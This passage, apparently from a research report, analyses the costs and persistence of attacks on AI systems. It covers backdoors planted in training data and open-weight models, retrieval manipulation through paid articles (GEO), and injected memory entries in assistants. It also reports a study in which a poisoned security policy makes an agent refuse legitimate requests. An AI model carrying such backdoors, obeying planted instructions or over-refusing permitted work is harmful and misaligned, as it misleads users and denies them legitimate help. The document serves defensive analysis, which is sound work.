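Short-sighted attackers did nearly as well here as those who knew the future, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The results differ because Margiotta's team tuned the value their attackers placed on the next step until it could stand in for the whole future. An attacker therefore needs a good estimate of how long the effect of each push will last, but not an elaborate plan.

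### Poison that waits for one batch

A developer who monitors accuracy can stop training when it starts to fall. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to get past such monitoring. For a while, the poison leaves accuracy almost unchanged but shifts the weights so that one particular later batch, which can consist entirely of honest data, will do great damage.

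In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier for 20,000 clean steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then for 1,000 poisoned steps, which made up 4.76% of training. Accuracy was still 82.09% after the poisoned steps, but a single update on the chosen batch reduced it to 27.66%. Without the earlier poisoned steps, an ordinary poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

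The fall to 27.66% occurred in the tests of federated learning, where participants send changes to the weights instead of data. Outsiders who supply only data have less control. When Pang and colleagues restricted the attacker to barely visible image changes, the largest drop was about 11 percentage points, from 80.2% to 69.1%. When the attacker could alter only a tenth of each batch, the drop was about six points.

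The attacker also has to know the model's state during training and which batch will come last, and an outsider can see neither. A developer who tests each version before release, as Cursor did with Composer, would notice a collapse in accuracy and discard the update, so the attack mainly threatens systems that deploy each update without testing it. Still, the experiment shows that a stable accuracy score is weak evidence that nobody is poisoning the data.

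Limiting how far one update can move the weights also reduced the damage. Under the strictest limit in the federated tests, accuracy after the final batch was 80.98%. However, such limits also slow learning from legitimate data.

### When no affordable attack exists

Some learning problems are expensive to poison even if the developer takes no precautions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for identifying them. The learner goes through *N* episodes, taking a series of actions and collecting rewards in each. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular behaviour and can change any reward before the learner sees it, at a cost proportional to the change. An attack counts as affordable if its total cost grows more slowly than *N*, so that the average cost per episode falls towards zero.

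The test looks for a false set of rewards that makes the attacker's preferred action better than every alternative by some margin ε, counting future rewards, in every situation the preferred behaviour leads to. The rewards for the preferred action itself must stay the same, and the false rewards must be limited in size and have the same mathematical form as the real ones. If the largest possible ε is positive, the attacker can succeed while falsifying rewards less and less often, because only departures from the preferred behaviour need false rewards, and a learner trained on those rewards departs from it less and less. If the largest ε is zero or negative, the learner never settles on the preferred behaviour, and the attacker has to keep falsifying rewards at a rate that doesn't fall.

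The second case can arise, for example, in a shop whose recommender predicts customers' satisfaction as a straight-line function of price. A straight line is always highest at one end, so the recommender can learn to favour the cheapest product or the most expensive one, but never one in between. A seller of a mid-priced product therefore can't train a lasting preference for it into the recommender, and has to keep corrupting the feedback for as long as they want it recommended.

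Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on simplified versions of three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards. The attacker achieved the goal in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases where it predicted failure. An attacker who has to learn about the environment during the attack can still succeed under some further conditions. The cost then grows roughly as *N*^(3/4), where *N* is the number of episodes, so sixteen times as many episodes cost about eight times as much.

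The theorem applies to problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Large language models can also represent nonlinear functions, so the restrictions that make some attacks impossible in the linear case probably block few attacks on them. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls all rewards, whereas someone who votes on a chatbot's answers controls very few.

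The low-effort attacks get easier over time because the learner stops trying the alternatives. The same mechanism may still apply to a model that learns from users' reactions, because it gets no reactions to suggestions it no longer makes. Poison that discourages a chatbot from mentioning a rival's product might therefore outlast poison that promotes the attacker's own, since users can reject a recommendation only if they see it.

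### How fast planted behaviour fades

The best measurements for language models come from the language-switching experiments on Pythia by Souly and colleagues. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued pre-training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor weakened slowly and unevenly, in a way that depended on how the poison had been spread across batches. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, Souly's team drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

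In another run, the researchers poisoned the model near the end of its original training, then trained it on clean data for 995 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Under that pattern, it falls as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, because phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set it off just after the poisoning but soon did so only rarely. A backdoor planted early is therefore weaker by the time of release, but harder to discover by accident.

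Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour worked much faster. In a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 German questions with English answers cut the success rate sharply, and 100 cut it to below 30%. The models and planted behaviours differed, so the numbers of examples aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Developers can remove most of the planted behaviour with few examples if they know what it is. Otherwise they have to wait for it to fade.

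Planting can also be much quicker than fading. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, studied a model owner who hands each training step to one of many outside trainers, some of them malicious. Let *q* be the chance that a step goes to an honest trainer, and *k* the number of honest steps in a row that a backdoor survives. In the attacker's best case, one malicious step is enough to revive a faded backdoor. The backdoor is then inactive only if the last *k* + 1 steps were all honest, so in the long run it is active for a share

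$$1 - q^{\,k+1}$$

of the time. With *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, this comes to 47%. In an experiment with a small image classifier, the backdoor took about two malicious steps to plant and survived about 27 honest ones. At that rate, an attacker with one step in ten could keep it active 95% of the time.

When half of the trainers in the experiment were malicious, honest updates alone hardly helped, and the backdoor worked in 99.52% of tests. Checking a tenth of the steps and giving less work to trainers who were caught reduced the success rate to 7.20%. A malicious trainer controls a whole training step and so has much more influence than an outsider who can only supply web pages or votes. But the calculation shows why an attacker doesn't have to poison every update cycle.

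Attackers can also design backdoors to last. *BadGCL* (2026) describes one for models that keep learning from graphs, or networks of linked items. Earlier backdoors of this kind decayed as the model learned new tasks, and they also made it forget old ones, which could give the attack away. The new backdoor persisted and left accuracy on old tasks high. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor spread to a new model that was trained to imitate the old one's answers to clean images, and it worked there more than 96% of the time. It spread because it used internal features that ordinary images activate all the time. Most backdoors depend on features that ordinary images rarely activate, so an imitator never learns them. The backdoor didn't always survive when the developer trained the new model on a different or narrower set of images. Developers who train new models on the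 output of old ones could pass on some backdoors, though both papers studied models very different from chatbots.

In systems that store what they learn as written rules, the effect of poisoning can fade only partly. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) describes an attack on a program that protects an AI agent by writing a new security rule whenever the agent has fallen for a hidden instruction. The researchers planted one instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The program recognized the attack but wrote a rule so broad that the agent then refused legitimate requests to add people. The agent's success rate on such requests fell from 100% to 36%, and to 52% in a second set of runs.

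After further normal use, the success rate recovered to between 60% and 65%. But the program never deleted the rule, and it still did worse on requests to add several people at once. Planting more attacks had no additional effect, so the attacker needed only one and didn't have to maintain it. The attack works only on agents that follow the hidden instruction, and three of the five models in the study did not. An operator could also find the planted rule in the program's memory and delete it.

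### What it costs to keep a planted behaviour alive

Suppose that a share *d* of the planted influence fades each month, and that new poison restores it example for example. To keep the full dose in effect, the attacker has to get *dn* new examples into training every month, which costs

$$u = \frac{d\,c\,n}{a}.$$

In the base case with *d* = 0.2 (an assumption), the upkeep *u* is 0.2 × $2,500, or $500 a month. The attacker has to pay it only if the original attack worked, so the break-even value becomes

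$$v^{*} = u + \frac{F + c\,n/a + L}{s\,T}.$$

Upkeep is worth paying if it makes the behaviour last longer. If it extends the lifetime from six months to 24, the break-even value falls from $2,500 a month to $1,125, made up of $500 in upkeep and $625 in entry cost spread over the 24 months. Once the attacker has paid the entry cost, only the upkeep matters to the decision to continue. An attacker whose planted behaviour brings in $800 a month therefore gains by maintaining it, even though that income would not have justified starting the attack.

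The formula assumes that a backdoor loses the same share of its strength every month and that half as much new poison repairs half as much damage. Real fading differs in several ways. If it is logarithmic, most of the loss comes soon after the poisoning, so an attacker who tops up the dose every month may keep adding poison just when its effect fades fastest, and would do better to wait. A backdoor also has a threshold dose, so 50 new documents might revive a fading one completely or do nothing. Fading also depends on the amount of clean training rather than the time elapsed, so the same backdoor could last a year in a model that its developer rarely updates and a week in one that changes several times a day.

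This last point matters most for feedback. The table applies the formula to the three estimates for 200 to 600,000 poisoned votes, with assumed fading rates of 20% a month and 20% a day:

| Assumed effect of large batches | Cost of the initial votes | Monthly upkeep, 20% fading a month | Monthly upkeep, 20% fading a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $270 | $54 | $1,620 |
| As with the learning rate | $20,300 | $4,060 | $121,800 |
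| Fully proportional | $812,000 | $162,400 | $4.9 million |

When the votes' effect fades daily, the attacker buys six times the initial number of votes every month. In a fast retraining loop, these repeated purchases could cancel out the advantage of quick feedback. They also require a steady supply of accounts, and each new set gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

Web pages are different because they stay online after a crawler has collected them. The developer's next crawl may pick up the same pages again at no further cost to the attacker. Even if the next model is trained from scratch and the old influence disappears, the attacker has to replace only the pages that have gone offline or no longer pass the filters. If 5% of the pages disappear each month (an assumption), upkeep in the base case is $125 instead of $500. An attacker can't reuse votes this way when a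 product trains only on reactions to its current version.

A backdoor planted on the web is therefore close to a one-time cost, provided that its trigger is rare and the pages stay up. Using feedback to poison what a chatbot says about a popular product is a recurring cost, because honest users keep voting on the same subject and the attacker has to keep outvoting them. If a developer finds and removes planted behaviour every month, the backdoor also becomes a recurring cost. The base-case attacker then pays $5,000 for each further month of income, ten times the upkeep of an undetected backdoor.

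## Who profits from manipulating AI systems, and by which route

Businesses already pay to change what chatbots recommend. The only open market that journalists and researchers have described so far is for generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of getting a brand or claim to appear in AI answers, by honest or dishonest means. Most GEO works through the pages a chatbot reads when it answers, without changing the model's weights.

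### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every 15 March, China's state broadcaster CCTV airs a programme that exposes companies for cheating consumers. China Media Project, which analyses Chinese media, reports that an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 for the 2026 edition. It supposedly had "quantum entanglement sensing" and could test its wearer's blood sugar. The insider used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program openly sold for about 40 yuan ($6), to produce reviews by fictional customers and experts and spread them across the web.

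Little more than a dozen articles were enough to get chatbots to recommend the wristband. Two mainstream chatbots began doing so within hours, and several were doing so three days later, according to Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*. ByteDance said that such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning capability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement may well be true, but it doesn't address the problem, because a model can reason correctly from false pages.

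### What sellers offer and who buys it

China Media Project reports that the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone found three-month subscriptions to generative engine optimization (GEO) services on Chinese shopping platforms for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One seller told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed them a top-three place on any AI platform.

A wider survey, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), found 13 GEO providers. Entry prices ran from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in the Chinese market, and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market. Some of these firms only track how often chatbots mention a client and help write the client's own texts, without planting any content.

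A typical seller picks the chatbots and questions that matter to the client, writes articles that answer those questions, and places them on paid news sites or on blog accounts at big web portals. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a report on the trade three months after the broadcast, explains how sellers prove they have delivered. They ask the chatbot a question before they start, when the brand doesn't appear, and again afterwards, when it does. They then keep testing different wordings and adjusting the articles.

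This is weak proof because the seller chooses the questions, a chatbot's answers change from day to day, and a mention doesn't necessarily lead to a sale. Some of the work may also be useless. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that several popular recommendations, such as adding question-and-answer blocks and author boxes to a page, were not associated with more citations. Sellers also can't honor a guarantee of a top-three place once four competitors have bought it. The founder of one GEO company told CCTV that businesses "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning" while doing it themselves.

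Many buyers are small or new brands. An industry official told Beijing Youth Daily that such companies can't afford to advertise on the big platforms, and that chatbots seldom mention them unprompted. Makers of health products, beauty products and household gadgets are also keen buyers, because their margins are high and their industries have few agreed standards. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that a chatbot's assessment of an established brand depends largely on what the model has already learned, while a little-known brand gets a consistent position only if the search tool finds something about it. Small brands therefore have the most to gain from planted pages.

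The broadcast didn't end the trade. Beijing Youth Daily found that the broadcast had made the business better known, and that sellers who used to offer to influence a model's answers now offer to improve the "accuracy" of its knowledge of a brand. China had no specific rules for GEO in March 2026, but its internet regulator has since made AI data poisoning a priority of an enforcement campaign. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. A lawyer told Beijing Youth Daily that Chinese authorities had punished few cases so far, partly because local officials were still getting to know the practice.

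### How often planted pages reach the answer

CCTV showed one success, and nobody knows how many attempts may have failed. Liu's team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the method more systematically on ten AI search tools: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese ones.

The researchers first asked each tool 120 questions and recorded which websites it cited. Baidu's Wenxin took 71% of its citations from just 20 sites, while DeepSeek took only about 21% from its top 20. On average, eight of each tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers then wrote articles on three subjects, with distinctive details so they could recognize their own text, and posted them on nine of these sites in April 2026. Every day for a week, they asked all ten tools the same questions.

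| Subject of the planted articles | Tools that cited one within a week | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An opinion on a much-discussed topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns count only answers from the day a tool first cited a planted article, so they leave out tools where the attempt failed. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

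Nothing else on the web covered the invented concept. The opinion had to compete with a great deal of existing discussion, and the invented product with real products, since the questions were about which one to buy. Liu and colleagues think that competition explains at least part of the difference, although the three subjects also differed in other ways. The third row is the most relevant to a GEO client. Even after a tool had begun citing the articles about the product, fewer than one answer in 20 repeated their claims about it.

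Invented topics get into AI answers more often than Southern (2026) suggests in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, which says that the other topics mostly weren't picked up. That is right for the main experiment, but the researchers also invented ten more subjects, including products, foods and places, and posted only three articles on each. Nine of the ten got into at least one tool's answers. The typical subject reached about five of the ten tools, and 28.8% of all answers repeated a planted detail. Most published demonstrations share the weakness that no true information competes with the false claim. In January 2026, for example, a writer for Search Engine Journal blogged about a Google update that never happened, and Google's AI Overviews repeated it within 24 hours.

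Where an article appeared mattered more than how many articles there were. In all five paired tests, a single article on a site that the tools often cited showed up before a matching one on a site they rarely cited. On one of the rarely cited sites, 20 articles were needed to get any result, and on a self-hosted blog, 40 articles had no effect within a week. On an often-cited site, going from one article to 20 raised the number of citations from 24 to 128, though each quantity was tested on a different invented subject.

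Liu and colleagues also paid a Chinese seller $14 to promote an invented medical imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the seller had published 13 posts on five sites, from accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details. In the main experiment, Doubao had cited the invented concept on the first day, a month after ByteDance said that such systems did not affect it.

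In one purchase, 13 posts cost $14, or $1.08 each, close to the $1 assumed in the base case. The estimates for poisoned web data had lacked an actual price, though a single purchase can't show how often sellers succeed. The price covers writing the post and publishing it through an established account, but doesn't guarantee that the post will still be online when a crawler visits.

### Whether the pages also reach the weights

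Chinese media call all this "AI poisoning", a term that doesn't distinguish between corrupting a model's training data and planting articles for it to retrieve when it answers a question. A chatbot that recommends a wristband hours after the first article appeared has retrieved the articles rather than learned about the wristband in training. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that planting articles is more like handing the model a doctored reference library than brainwashing it.

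Lian also warned of a slower effect. Later models may cite and train on the planted articles, until a claim that started from one source seems to have many. This is plausible, but no one seems to have measured it for GEO material. The closest evidence comes from open datasets, whose filters let through about 3% of one kind of junk page and 4% of planted comments. If GEO articles got through at the same rate as the comments, the 13 posts bought for $14 would on average add half a post to a training set. Getting 250 through would take 6,250 posts, or about $6,700 at the same price. But the figure of 250 comes from backdoor experiments, and a model might need fewer articles to learn about a product that nobody else has written about.

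A seller who works for one client for years could publish enough articles about that client to influence an AI system without trying to. A large seller with 200 clients doesn't get the same cumulative effect, because articles about a blood pressure monitor don't help promote a brand of liquor.

### Entries in an assistant's memory

Some companies plant their advertising in the notes that an AI assistant keeps about its user. Microsoft (2026) calls this "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

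Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sells security products. Companies can create the buttons with free software, so the cost is close to zero. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or whether anyone bought anything as a result. The effect varied between assistants, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

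Each entry affects one person, whereas a planted web page can reach everyone who asks a certain question. But that person was already reading the company's website and is a likelier customer than most. Herley describes how "Nigerian" scammers use an absurd story to find the people worth pursuing. The company finds them through who clicks the button, and it pays nothing when the others don't.

The software that manages the memory affects how long an entry lasts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems with an agent that worked through a series of tasks in email, banking, travel and office chat. The agent came across one planted instruction near the start and later carried it out in at least one other task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers used another AI model to improve the instruction's wording, the range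 rose to 30–71%.

The instruction had less effect when the researchers first filled the agent's memory with about 50 earlier conversations. It then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system, because the planted note was one of many entries the agent might retrieve. Heavy users of an assistant are therefore harder targets than new ones, and an advertiser can't expect one click to keep working for years. The user can also open the list of saved memories and delete the entry.

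### Poisoned open-weight models

An attacker can download an open-weight model, train a backdoor into it and publish the result as an improved version. Because the attacker controls the training, the model trains on every poisoned example, and neither the admission rate nor the placement cost applies.

Training a poisoned model is cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100 (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026; TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar test by one person, who needed a single graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours per model. The models behaved normally until asked to change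 a file belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and then added malicious code every time.

Those figures leave out the difficulty of getting people to use the poisoned model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a poisoned version is a new file with a different digital fingerprint, so anyone who uses the developer's original release is safe. The attacker has to offer something the original lacks or trick people into taking the wrong file. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts a million or more, so one poisoned model will probably attract few users by itself.

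A backdoor that adds flaws to software suits a criminal who wants to break into computers. It is less suited to selling wristbands, because few people download models to run themselves, and those who do are technically minded. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned models and training datasets can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands. Criminals can more easily use sites that host models to spread ordinary malware packed into the models' files. The security company JFrog found such malicious code in 400 models on Hugging Face, according to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, but that count doesn't show how many models have poisoned weights.

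### Why a profit-seeker would choose a substitute

The table compares these methods with the base case for poisoning web data. Everything in the last row is an assumption except the dose it is based on.

| Method | Cost | Time until it works | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval manipulation | $14 for 13 posts; $520 to $4,765 for three months | An hour to a week | Until better pages displace it | People whose questions bring up the page |
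| Entry in an assistant's memory | Almost nothing | One click | Until the user deletes it or other notes crowd it out | One person per click |
| Poisoned open-weight model | Under $100, plus the cost of attracting users | Once somebody downloads it | As long as they keep the file | Users of that version |
| Poisoned web data (base case) | $7,500 | Months | Six months | Everyone who uses the model |

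Retrieval manipulation can continue after the attacker deletes the articles behind it. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, and Doubao still cited some of them four days later. But a seller in the CCTV report said that GEO firms have to keep feeding chatbots new articles to hold their clients' positions.

GEO can have a lower or higher break-even point than poisoning the weights, depending on the subscription price. If a three-month subscription works half the time, as the base-case attack does, the cheapest one breaks even at $347 a month and the most expensive at $3,177, compared with $2,500 for poisoning. GEO's main advantage is speed. A subscriber who can see within a week whether the brand appears can start with a $14 trial and stop if it fails, while a poisoner pays the full $7,500 upfront and finds out months later whether the attack worked.

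Suppose the cheapest subscription works nine times out of ten, and the client renews it once to cover six months. The 90% is an assumption, and a generous one. If a recommendation from retrieval is worth $v_r$ a month, the expected profit is $5.4\,v_r - \$1{,}040$. If the same recommendation planted in the weights is worth $v_w$ a month, the base-case attack earns $3\,v_w - \$7{,}500$. Poisoning the weights is more profitable only when

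$$v_w > 1.8\,v_r + \$2{,}153.$$

A small business that could make $1,000 a month through retrieval would need the planted behaviour to bring in almost $4,000 a month. A larger one that could make $10,000 a month through retrieval would need it to bring in about $20,000.

Poisoning the weights might have an advantage over retrieval manipulation where chatbots answer without searching, or where a few web pages won't change an answer the model learned in training. *What Drives AI Citations?* suggests that markets with established brands fit this description. But those markets also have the most honest text, so an attacker would need more poisoned text. Poisoning the weights is cheapest for subjects that nobody writes about, but retrieval manipulation also works well for those subjects.

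Sellers of poisoned weights would also struggle to prove they had delivered. A GEO seller can ask the chatbot the same question before and after the work. A seller of poisoned weights would have to ask the client to wait for the next model, and if that model recommended the product, neither of them could tell whether the poisoning was the cause. Dishonest sellers could take the money, do nothing and point to the successes that happened by chance. Buyers who know this will pay little, so a seller who really could poison a model would do better to use the skill themselves.

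GEO also carries less legal risk than planting a hidden backdoor in another company's product, at least for now. Much of it looks like marketing, and it is hard to prove that a particular article was part of a paid campaign. A company caught planting a backdoor would find it harder to claim that it was only advertising.

### Attackers who need no sales

Governments and activists don't need customers, so we can learn little about them from the break-even value. They can work at a loss, and some can wait years for a result.

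The best-known case of propaganda aimed at chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone seemed to read them, and the group suggested that the articles were meant for crawlers that collect training data. A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

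*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. In its tests of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references tended to appear when a question fell into a data void, a subject that reliable media had barely covered. Both figures can be right because the two tests asked different questions. NewsGuard started from claims that the network was known to promote, whereas someone who asks about the war in Ukraine in general terms will seldom see its articles. Liu's results, from a quite different field, fit the data-void explanation, since planted text did best where it had no competition.

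Neither test shows whether the articles have changed any model's weights. If filters let through 3% of them, 108,000 a year would reach training, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor. But this comparison probably greatly overstates the network's chances, because most of its articles are copies, which developers try to remove, and they cover thousands of subjects that often have plenty of other text written about them.

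The activists behind Poison Fountain, the project that supplies faulty code for AI crawlers, say openly that they want to damage AI. They regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and think regulation has come too late. Since January 2026 they have called on website owners to hide links to the code in their pages. One member claims that the people involved work for big American AI companies, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026).

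Volunteers lend their websites, so the project pays almost nothing to place its code, and StarCoder2's filters let nearly all of the project's code through. Achieving the project's goal is harder. Damage to a model's general quality depends on the share of bad data, so the volunteers must supply more of it as training sets grow. Assuming that noticeable harm requires 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set, they would have to get 15 billion tokens into training, or 15 million files of 1,000 tokens each. Landymore notes that nobody knows how many websites will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter out the code. No developer has publicly blamed the project for a worse model.

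### Whether anyone is paid to poison weights

Journalists and researchers have thoroughly documented paid manipulation of what AI systems retrieve, down to the price of a single post. Microsoft has documented companies that plant advertising in assistants' memory. The clearest commercial case of manipulating a model's weights is still the attacks on Gmail's spam filter, which served the spammers' own business.

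No public report appears to identify anyone who paid to have a language model's weights changed, or an attacker who made money from changing them. There are rumours of such a trade. An AI-written summary on an OECD website, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), claims that a covert industry in China injects false data and backdoors into large models. Chinese media also use "poisoning" for GEO, so much of that industry may consist of the article sellers CCTV exposed. Researchers testing what was possible created the open-weight model backdoors that have become public this year.

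The lack of public reports is only moderate evidence that nobody poisons training data this way. Planted web pages are easier to detect, because anyone can see them and chatbots often cite the pages they have read. A slight preference in a model's weights leaves no citation, and outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models for its cause. A company that had paid to create such a preference would have good reason to keep quiet, and a developer that found one might too. Such attacks are probably rare among small advertisers, given the cost and the fact that they can buy 13 posts for $14 instead. The cost is weaker evidence about what a large company or an intelligence service might try.

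## Defences that make contributing data more expensive

A developer can limit who contributes training data, how much influence each contributor has, and how soon new contributions reach training. Most of these limits raise the attacker's placement cost *c* or lower the admission rate *a*. They also inconvenience honest contributors, who have less reason than an attacker to put up with it.

AI developers publish little about how they keep out people with many accounts. Social networks and email providers have faced the problem for longer, and researchers have measured how these companies' defences changed the price of a fake account.

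### The market for Twitter accounts

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. Sellers delivered 90% of the orders within three days, and no price rose by more than 3 cents.

Twitter's obstacles included email confirmation and CAPTCHAs. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, 56% more than the $30 for those without. Twitter showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, when several sign-ups came from the same network address. Sellers failed 92% of the sign-ups that triggered one, but they could keep trying, and they avoided most CAPTCHAs by using fresh network addresses.

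Checks on the device and its connection had similar limits. The larger sellers could use more than 10,000 network addresses in a day, and one seller faked a different browser signature for every account. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of criminal markets by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes a service that rented out 15,000 to 30,000 addresses for $250 a month. For a poisoner, this rent is part of the fixed cost *F*, because it doesn't depend on how many votes the attacker casts. One month's rent would add 5% to the $5,000 assumed in the base case.

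A minimum account age also does little to stop a patient attacker. Half of the Twitter accounts were at least 31 days old when the researchers bought them, and one seller's accounts were typically 323 days old. Sellers advertised age as an advantage, because Twitter needed stronger evidence to suspend an old account. Twitter eventually caught only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed idle. A minimum age slows an attacker who has no stock of old accounts, but it also excludes feedback from every honest newcomer.

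Finally, the researchers wrote a program that recognized fake accounts by the sellers' habits, such as how they made up names and how fast they completed the sign-up form. Twitter used it to suspend an estimated 95% of the several million accounts these sellers had registered. Few honest users were affected, since only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and 93% of those requests came from fake accounts too.

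The researchers then bought 14,067 more accounts, 90% of which Twitter had already suspended. Two weeks later the figure was down to 54%. List prices hardly changed, but without the free replacements that many sellers offered for 48 hours, a buyer would have paid ten times the list price per working account at first and about twice the list price after two weeks. Twitter had suspended the sellers' existing stock but had not yet made it any harder to register new accounts.

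### Phone verification at Google

Phone numbers are harder to get in bulk than email addresses. In 2013 the Twitter sellers advertised phone-verified Facebook accounts for 45 cents to $1.50 each, and unverified ones for 10 cents. According to the 2015 survey, phone verification raised the price of a thousand Google accounts from roughly $30 to $500. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, found that prices ranged from $85 to $500 per thousand. At $85, verification raised the price less than threefold.

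Over eight months of tracking, the price of the cheaper Google accounts fell by 30–40%. Sellers had discovered free internet phone numbers. By combining several free services, they could register 25 accounts for each CAPTCHA they solved. This method produced 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

In January, Google blocked the free numbers behind the trick. It also limited other known internet phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each. Prices rose 43–67% from their low point, back to their earlier level. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts. The main supplier of internet numbers accounted for only 12% of them, down from 80%. The cheapest route had stayed closed for at least three months, but the trade continued. Sellers had found internet phone services that the researchers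 hadn't seen before, and were registering as many accounts per number as Google allowed.

Over the longer run, getting around phone verification has not become more expensive. Sellers advertised phone verification for 10 to 25 cents per number in 2013, and Russian and American verifications cost 8 to 26 cents in 2025. The comparison is rough because the platforms differ, but inflation alone should have raised the price by more than a third.

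Some disposable phone numbers are free. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) monitored 17,141 of them on 29 websites that display incoming text messages to anyone. A service can collect and block these numbers, but that also blocks honest people who use them to keep their own numbers private. Stricter checks at phone companies may only move the problem. According to Commsrisk, a website about fraud and other risks in telecoms, complicit resellers now sell scammers internet phone accounts that have already passed an identity check.

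Blocking whole phone companies would hurt many honest users. At the most abused supplier of internet phone numbers, 41% of sign-ups were legitimate, and at the next seven companies, 91% to 99% were. Limiting each number to one account is milder, but it still affects families who share a phone.

The Google researchers recommend watching black-market prices, because a falling price is an early sign that a defence has stopped working. An AI developer could do this cheaply, since a hundred fake chatbot accounts would cost $29 at the price of 29 cents each assumed earlier.

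### One account, one vote

A poisoner values an account only for the influence it brings, so limiting the votes counted per account makes an attack more expensive. Suppose an attack needs 200 votes and every vote reaches training. Without a limit, one account could cast all 200. If only one vote per account counts, the attacker needs 200 accounts. At 29 cents each, this raises the total cost of accounts from 29 cents to $58, which is still only about 1% of the base-case fixed cost.

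The cap has a large effect only when accounts are expensive. The table extends the earlier estimate, in which the attacker casts 2,000 votes to get 200 into training.

| Assumed price of an account | Break-even value per month, ten votes per account | Break-even value per month, one vote per account |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | $1,757 | $1,931 |
| $5 | $2,071 | $5,071 |
| $20 | $3,071 | $15,071 |

The cap raises the break-even value by a tenth if accounts cost 29 cents each, and almost fivefold if they cost $20. A developer could bring the price to around $20 by training only on feedback from paying subscribers, though an attacker might use free trials or stolen cards, so the real cost could be well below that. The developer would also lose the feedback of honest users on free plans, who would no longer have any influence on how the model develops.

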